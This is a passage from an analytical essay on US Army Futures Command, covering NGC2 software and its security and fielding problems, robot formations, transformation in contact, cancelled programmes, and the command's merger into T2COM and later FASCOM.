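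Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's boss, said the memo was part of the process for sorting and reducing security flaws.

Garciga had a point, because prototypes are meant to expose flaws. But this one had gone to a working division without user permissions or activity logs, which are basic features of any system that holds secrets. Those omissions are also hard to reconcile with Anduril's claim that the whole thing was routine.

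Army officials told Axios that by August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Every application went through code scans and a technical review before soldiers used it, and Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defenses during a year of trials. These checks address the complaint in the memo about unassessed applications, but they do not by themselves stop users from opening files they have no need to see.

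### Tests and fielding

The closest thing to an independent test of NGC2 came from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the office that buys the system but still part of the Army. According to GAO's summary of the command's report, testers saw progress in all four layers, including the AI tools and data sharing with allies, during a trial with the 4th Infantry Division in January and February 2026. They found the communications resilient, but the trial had not pushed them to full capacity. They left it to later events to test how the data layer and the cloud interact under jamming and poor connections, and to examine the system's vulnerabilities more closely.

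Capstone 6, in July 2026, was much harder. About 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days against a trained opposing force. DefenseScoop had a reporter there for four of those days (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026). Soldiers liked some of the AI tools and the live tracking of friendly positions. But hardware overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connection problems were also fairly frequent, and some applications left out data that soldiers needed.

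The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" anyway, but Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Officials expected delivering the software to large headquarters to be easier than delivering the radios and small computers to units in the field.

The Army has begun fielding NGC2 on that basis. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas started receiving the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). It did not yet have the data layer or the applications, the parts that would fix Rainey's data problem. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is due to get all four layers.

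The Army had by then chosen Anduril over Lockheed to lead the common data layer. Anduril's new contract is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, including $162.8 million for the first part, for I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine companies shared another $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

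Rainey had wanted a handful of companies rather than one. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders*, a report from an Army association meeting, he says industry will always be ahead of the military on AI and warns against "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Anduril says it agrees that no company should control the whole system. The Army can swap applications fairly easily, but replacing the data layer under all of them would be much harder, so it may already be partly locked in.

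I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, said in October that this depended on resources he did not control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found no schedule of which units would get it each year after 2027, and no estimate of the total cost. Army officials put the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's set at over $1 billion, about ten times the value of the prototype agreement with Anduril. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps, although lighter divisions should be cheaper.

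### Buying software, and money that cannot move

DefenseScoop's report on Rainey's retirement lists better software buying among the successes he claimed. In March 2024, Wormuth had issued a policy directing the Army to keep software requirements short, contract more flexibly and continue improving programs after delivery. NGC2 fits that policy well. For most of its software, the Army used a Pentagon process in which small teams of users, testers, programmers and security specialists release updates often.

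AFC also had its own technical staff. Its Software Factory in Austin taught soldiers to write applications, and its AI center in Pittsburgh worked with Carnegie Mellon University. But the Army relied on companies for the core of NGC2, consistent with Rainey's view that industry would stay ahead.

Rainey's complaint that AFC could hardly move money applied to software too. At the Scale AI summit, he said he wanted Congress to fund command and control, for example, as a whole instead of through separate lines for radios and servers. The Army could then switch quickly to a better system when one came along. In September 2025 he said Army leaders had asked Congress for "not more money, but more flexibility". He named speed as the thing he was leaving unfinished and predicted a "gigantic acceleration" within six to 18 months.

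That winter, the final defense policy bill for fiscal 2026 withheld half of NGC2's allocation until the Army supplied more information on buying, testing and fielding it, Defense Daily reported. Rainey's complaint was fair, since a budget written two years ahead works badly for software. But Congress had reason to ask for a plan first, because the Army wanted $3.3 billion for NGC2 that fiscal year, by GAO's count, and nearly nine-tenths of it was for the hardware layers.

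### Robots and first contact

Rainey told the CSIS audience that the Army, himself included, had been drifting toward replacing people with machines. He came to prefer what AFC called human-machine integrated formations, units designed from the start to combine soldiers, crewed vehicles and robots. At Augusta he had called replacing a tank with a robot "misguided".

Rainey's slogan was "no blood for first contact". He believed a machine should be the first to meet a minefield, a roadside bomb or a waiting enemy, and according to Thompson, he called this a moral responsibility in December 2023. The robot would find or set off the danger, and the soldiers behind it would decide what to do next. At the McAleese conference, he described robots that would enter a building first or lay an explosive line charge to clear an obstacle. In Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of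 its soldiers*, he says such systems should be either superb and expensive or cheap enough to buy in bulk. He wanted to avoid spending most of the money on the 80 percent in between.

AFC started with platoons that included robots. By the end of 2023 it was forming a light infantry one at Fort Moore, Georgia, and a heavier one at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. Army schools then began working out what an artillery battery, an air defense battery and an engineer company with robots might look like.

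At Capstone 4 in March 2024, the Army moved up to a battalion, which held a live-fire exercise with robots at the National Training Center. Rainey said this had taken less than a year because he had banned briefings and PowerPoint until he could see humans and machines working together. He took the exercise as proof that the technology existed and that the only obstacle was the Army itself.

Targets on a live-fire range do not shoot back, so the exercise could not show how the battalion would cope once an enemy began destroying its robots. Rainey told the CSIS audience that he liked experiments because "it's OK to fail", but he did not say which robots took part, or how many broke down or lost contact with their operators.

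He had described the harder problem at Augusta, where he said the Army would have to link soldiers to robots, protect the link and settle on standard controllers. The Army had not finished that work when the 4th Infantry Division went to Fort Irwin in July 2026. Lawrence reported that soldiers there had new drones that were not connected to NGC2, so somebody still had to pass on what the drones detected.

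## Transformation in contact and the end of the command, 2024 to 2026

NGC2 and the robot platoons had to go into units that might need to fight at any time. "We only have one Army at a time," Rainey told Defense News in July 2023 (*Seven questions with Gen. Rainey, head of US Army Futures Command*). He found 2030 and 2040 useful for planning and budgeting, but had started to think about change in three periods instead. He laid out the scheme, which the Army calls continuous transformation, in a speech in Huntsville on 27 March 2024.

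### Three periods at once

Hurd (2024), in *Army Futures Command general lays out continuous transformation plan*, lists what Rainey put in each period. Hoyle (2024), in *Sustaining the Army’s Continuous Transformation*, adds how the Army carries them out. All three run at the same time:

- Transformation in contact covers the next 18 to 24 months. Working units receive new equipment early, use it, and report what should change. Rainey put loitering munitions here (drones that circle and then strike), along with human-machine integrated formations and defenses against drones for troops on the attack.
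- Deliberate transformation covers two to seven years. The Army builds whole formations through its regular budget and its regular study of how many units of each type it needs. Rainey's first priority was the network. He also listed the new assault aircraft, longer-range artillery and better engineer units, because the Army was "more likely to get stopped by the terrain" than by an enemy.
- Concept-driven transformation covers seven to 15 years, or roughly the 2030s. This is where Rainey put his plan to merge firing on the enemy with air defense. He also wanted lighter armored units, more war games, and light infantry divisions that were deadlier and harder to destroy.

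Work in one period is supposed to affect work in the others. For example, if an infantry company tries a small commercial drone and likes it, the company can get a few more within months. Supplying every company in the Army requires a budget for operators, spare parts and instructors, which is work for the second period. If war games suggest that jamming will make that kind of drone useless by 2035, the Army should not buy ten years' supply.

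Rainey developed the scheme later in 2024 in three articles for Military Review, an Army journal. He argued that promising technology should go to units as soon as it is useful, even in small quantities, and improve there. The regular budget was a poor fit for this approach, and he often complained about it. Planners were also working on the budget problem and on getting the Army's laboratories to share data across the three periods. The Modern War Institute's *How the Army Should Run* suggests a cloud-based war game in which the Army could try out a future version of the Precision Strike Missile before any unit received it.

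### George's initiative and AFC's part in it

Transformation in contact was the initiative of Gen. Randy George, who became the Army's chief of staff in 2023 (Lacdan, 2024). Rainey made it the first of his three periods of transformation. The general idea was older. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Experimentation Experiment*, the first multidomain task force had worked like a startup since 2017, trying out unfinished tools during exercises in the Pacific.

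AFC relied on ASA(ALT) and the Army's other major commands to handle the initiative's buying, doctrine, training and delivery. AFC wrote the requirements, collected soldiers' comments and used them to revise equipment and tactics. It had been building up for this kind of work. Rainey told Thompson that experiments and analysis had grown by about 20 percent in 2023.

The Army started with three light brigades, from the 101st Airborne Division in Kentucky, the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii and the 10th Mountain Division in New York. Each would take its new equipment and organization to one of the Army's combat training centers, where a trained opposing force fights the visiting unit.

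### The brigade in Hawaii

The 25th Division's 2nd Brigade learned in February 2024 that the Army had picked it for transformation in contact. *Empowering Change* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) describes the next eight months. Brian Hester, AFC's senior enlisted soldier, and Garrett O'Keefe, the brigade's senior enlisted soldier, wrote it with Katie Smith of AFC's communications office.

The brigade had to turn its two infantry battalions and a cavalry squadron, which scouts ahead, into three infantry battalions. On 2 April it became a "light brigade combat team (prototype)". Because the squads, platoons and companies had changed, they had to repeat their live-fire exercises. By the end of June the brigade had certified nine maneuver companies and three of a new type called cross-domain effects companies. The last of the live-fire exercises included short-range reconnaissance drones, quiet powered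 carts for carrying loads, electronic warfare and defenses against small drones.

The brigade also gave up equipment, including the RQ-7 Shadow, an older and larger drone. Leaders gave its operators and mechanics commercial parts and let them build, repair and fly small drones. The brigade looked at using drones to resupply companies and putting commercial trackers on airdropped supplies so soldiers could find them in rough country. It had its own range with permanently restricted airspace, so squads could fly drones and practice under simulated jamming on short notice.

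None of this equipment came with formal doctrine. Sergeants worked out how to use it by a method they called "Try, fail, then try again", and wrote more than 20 training plans and sets of procedures. In August the brigade fought its sister brigade in a field exercise. In October it trained at the Pacific combat training center, and Hester and O'Keefe say this training "validated the entire formation".

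At the start of that last exercise, George had asked the brigade whether it was more mobile, whether it was more lethal, and how it knew. Hester and O'Keefe quote these questions under the heading "What Gets Measured, Gets Done", but they give no measurements, such as travel times or counts of targets hit or soldiers lost, and no comparison with the old brigade. They show that a brigade can reorganize in eight months and still get through a hard exercise. That is an achievement, but it does not establish whether the brigade was more lethal or how it would know.

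The Army expanded the effort anyway. George announced a second round, Transformation in Contact 2.0, at the Army association's annual meeting in October 2024, according to Army Sustainment's *Redesigning Sustainment Organizations through Transformation in Contact 2.0* (2025). It included whole divisions as well as brigades. George said in remarks reported by Defense Daily that by the end of fiscal 2025 it would cover every warfighting function, including protection and supply.

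### A loitering munition's route to the infantry

Rainey used loitering munitions as an example of how the fast route was supposed to work. The Army saw both sides in Ukraine use them to find and hit targets that a soldier on the ground could not see. AFC then issued a directed requirement, which lets the Army buy what it urgently needs without first going through the full cycle of drafts and prototypes.

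When Rainey spoke in March 2024, the Army was still buying the weapon. That August it gave AeroVironment, the maker of the Switchblade, a contract worth up to $990 million over five years to supply infantry battalions. In January 2025 Hester and O'Keefe described the Army's program for these weapons, Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance, as something units were still incorporating, and did not list it among the equipment in the brigade's live-fire exercises.

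That is quick for Army purchasing, which often takes a decade. But Russia had invaded Ukraine almost three years earlier. The directed requirement shortened the paperwork, but the Army still had to find the money, sign a contract, wait for production and train the soldiers.

### Complaints about the new brigades

The delay mattered because the Army was taking other weapons away. *The State of the US Army* (2026) criticizes the Army for eliminating light infantry battalions' anti-tank companies and their brigades' cavalry squadrons in 2024. Light units also lost armored vehicles and received the Infantry Squad Vehicle, which the article calls "essentially a dune buggy". Fourteen of the 31 active maneuver brigades are light infantry, and the article questions whether they could stand up to Russian or Chinese armor and massed artillery except in close terrain.

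The case for the change is that a fast vehicle is harder to find and that a loitering munition can destroy a tank from much farther away than an anti-tank company could. This may well be right, but only if units have the munitions. Rainey had placed stronger light infantry divisions in the period seven to 15 years away, while the cuts came in the first period.

Christopher Jordan, an armor officer who teaches the Army's course for cavalry leaders, wrote in *Transformation in Context* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that the Army was doing well with technology and organization but not with doctrine. His example was the multifunctional reconnaissance company, which has to do the job of a cavalry squadron using drones and other new tools. The company had no doctrine to start from, and Jordan found it unclear how it would manage. He compared this to the 1930s, when several armies had tanks but the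 Germans got much more out of theirs because they had a consistent idea of how to use them.

Jordan objected that small units were each inventing methods that someone would later have to fit together. Hester and O'Keefe had a partial answer, since the Infantry School and some National Guard and Reserve units were already using the brigade's lessons. However, procedures that work for one brigade in Hawaii may need a lot of rewriting for Poland.

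The sergeants also wrote that units cannot maintain two sets of equipment or stay proficient on both, so new rifles and trucks have to replace the old ones. Soldiers do not always want to give up the old equipment. Tom Galvin, who teaches at the Army War College, described in War Room (2025) a workshop he ran for a command that had to choose which equipment to discard. Nearly everyone agreed that the Army had to prepare for a major war. But some participants were close to tears as they explained how a particular piece of equipment had saved their lives in Iraq or Afghanistan, and said the Army should get rid of something else.

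At a second workshop, Galvin divided about 50 people into six groups to work on six problems with their organization's transformation. He concluded that all six came from the same failure to explain the plan. Senior leaders sent many messages, but these were the talking points they used with outsiders, and parts of the plan did not exist yet. Galvin did not name the two commands he wrote about, and neither was necessarily a transformation in contact unit, but his finding fits an effort that changes units before writing the doctrine.

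### The scout helicopter, the cannon and the Booker

According to Thompson, Rainey told an Army association breakfast on 13 December 2023 that deliberate modernization was on track and that AFC had done everything it wanted to do that year. Within three months the Army canceled two of its largest modernization programs.

The first was the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, an armed scout helicopter. The Army canceled it on 8 February 2024, after spending about $2 billion and before either competing prototype had flown. George said the war in Ukraine had shown that aerial reconnaissance had fundamentally changed, because drones and satellites could do much of the work more cheaply. The Army kept the larger assault aircraft that Richardson had defended in 2022, and Rainey called it "an absolute must".

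In March 2024 the Army ended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery program, which was developing a long-barreled gun that Richardson had told senators was on track for delivery in fiscal 2023. Assistant Secretary Douglas Bush said the prototypes had not performed well enough to go into production. In trials the barrels had worn out after relatively few rounds.

AFC kept its requirement for a longer-range cannon. According to Hurd, Rainey said an artillery study had found that changes to the shells could extend the range significantly, and AFC was also looking at propellants. If the study is right, the Army may have spent years on a new gun when better ammunition for its existing guns would have met much of the need.

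In a third cancellation, the Army stopped buying the Booker in June 2025. Rainey had used the light combat vehicle a year earlier to explain transformation, but it turned out to be too heavy for many of the places where light infantry would need it.

The secretary and the chief of staff, not AFC, decided whether to cancel the helicopter, the cannon and the Booker. But AFC was responsible for requirements, and its teams had promoted the helicopter and the cannon since the command's first year. The case against AFC is weaker for the Booker because the Army had settled on the basic idea before the command existed.

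Gen. Mark Milley, who had pushed for the creation of AFC, told Defense News in 2022 that the command had turned more programs into reality in two years than the Army had in the previous four. Military Times repeated the claim in 2025 but noted that some of those programs were already in development when AFC took them over.

### Merging AFC with TRADOC

In May 2025 the Army announced the Army Transformation Initiative, under a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that called for a "leaner, more lethal force". The initiative aimed to cut the number of posts for generals and reorganize the offices that write requirements and buy weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025). It would also merge the 52-year-old TRADOC with AFC, which was not yet seven years old.

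George said that fewer headquarters and simpler lines of authority would remove redundancy and send talented people back to fighting units. Another reason for the merger was that brigades like the one in Hawaii were receiving equipment from one command and waiting for doctrine from another. A Small Wars Journal article on the merger argues that the Army can no longer treat transformation and training as separate enterprises.

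John Ferrari, a retired major general at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that AFC had come mostly from TRADOC, so putting it back made sense. He said AFC's design had assumed that it would receive authority over buying, which it never did, and that it took a brave leader to admit that the experiment had not delivered the expected results.

Ferrari's explanation is persuasive but incomplete. AFC had lost its share of control over research and prototype money in 2022, and a command that cannot direct money has trouble forcing anyone to move faster. Putting AFC back into TRADOC did not restore that control, and it brought back the problem that had led Milley to separate them. Before 2018, according to Military Times, requirements had to compete for attention inside TRADOC with recruiting, training and officers' education. The merger put all four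 under one general again.

The ceremony took place in Austin early on 2 October 2025, the second day of a government shutdown, before a smaller crowd than the Army had expected. Soldiers put away the flags of both commands and unfurled that of Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. George spoke by video from the Pentagon and thanked AFC for getting NGC2 to a division "in record time".

Rainey defended both the creation of AFC, which he called "one of the boldest and best decisions" the Army had ever made, and the merger, which he called "a good decision for the Army". He said the merger was less about efficiencies than about opportunities, though Hegseth and George had presented it differently. His two opinions are compatible if AFC had done its job by showing that a four-star headquarters could work quickly in a technology city, but they are harder to reconcile if the Army still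 needed a general whose only job was to think about the future.

Rainey's deputy, David Hodne, succeeded him and was promoted to four-star general the same day, according to Borgeson (2025), in *Transformation and Training Command activated*. Rainey had predicted that Hodne would have more authority, with control of "basically the entire institutional Army". Hodne did get control of recruiting, training and doctrine, but ASA(ALT) remained in charge of buying.

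### What survived

Much of AFC continued under new names. T2COM kept the headquarters in Austin, and its three main parts were Recruiting Command, the former Combined Arms Center, and AFC's Futures and Concepts Center at Fort Eustis, Virginia. The Army Applications Laboratory, which connects startups with the Army, stayed in its Austin offices. The Army also kept the Software Factory but had not decided where to put it. Project Convergence continued too.

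The Futures and Concepts Center formally became Futures and Concepts Command on 12 February 2026, under Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry. It had more than 25,000 people and was responsible for concepts, experiments, requirements and research, according to *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (Borgeson, 2026). The new command had most of AFC's former responsibilities, but its three-star commander reported to a four-star general who had several other duties.

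The name lasted eight months. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, covering all the services. The next day the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, signed a memo ordering the Army to set up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. According to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, Telle did not specify who would lead it, where it would be or when it would start.

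Press reports then differed on whether FASCOM already existed. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*, wrote that Telle had established it on 1 October, while Singsit (2026), in *US Army to redesignate Futures Command as FASCOM*, described the change as still to come. Probably Telle ordered the command on 1 October and the acting chief of staff, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, created it by renaming McCurry's command. LaNeve announced at the Army association's meeting on 13 October that Futures and Concepts Command had a new name (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, describes FASCOM as the Army's part of Hegseth's new command. The Army said that a three-star general would lead FASCOM but did not name one.

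LaNeve wanted it to start with the corps, a much larger unit than the platoons and battalions in AFC's robot experiments. Its first tasks include autonomous artillery and boat units, and formations that pair crewed helicopters with drones so pilots can use the drones' sensors to find targets beyond the horizon. It also takes over the Army's research laboratories and the headquarters that runs joint experiments. Some of the Army's first robotics technicians, who graduated that month, will go to its experimental units.

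Telle gave a new acquisition executive under ASA(ALT) the job of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, so FASCOM will work under the same division of authority as AFC did.
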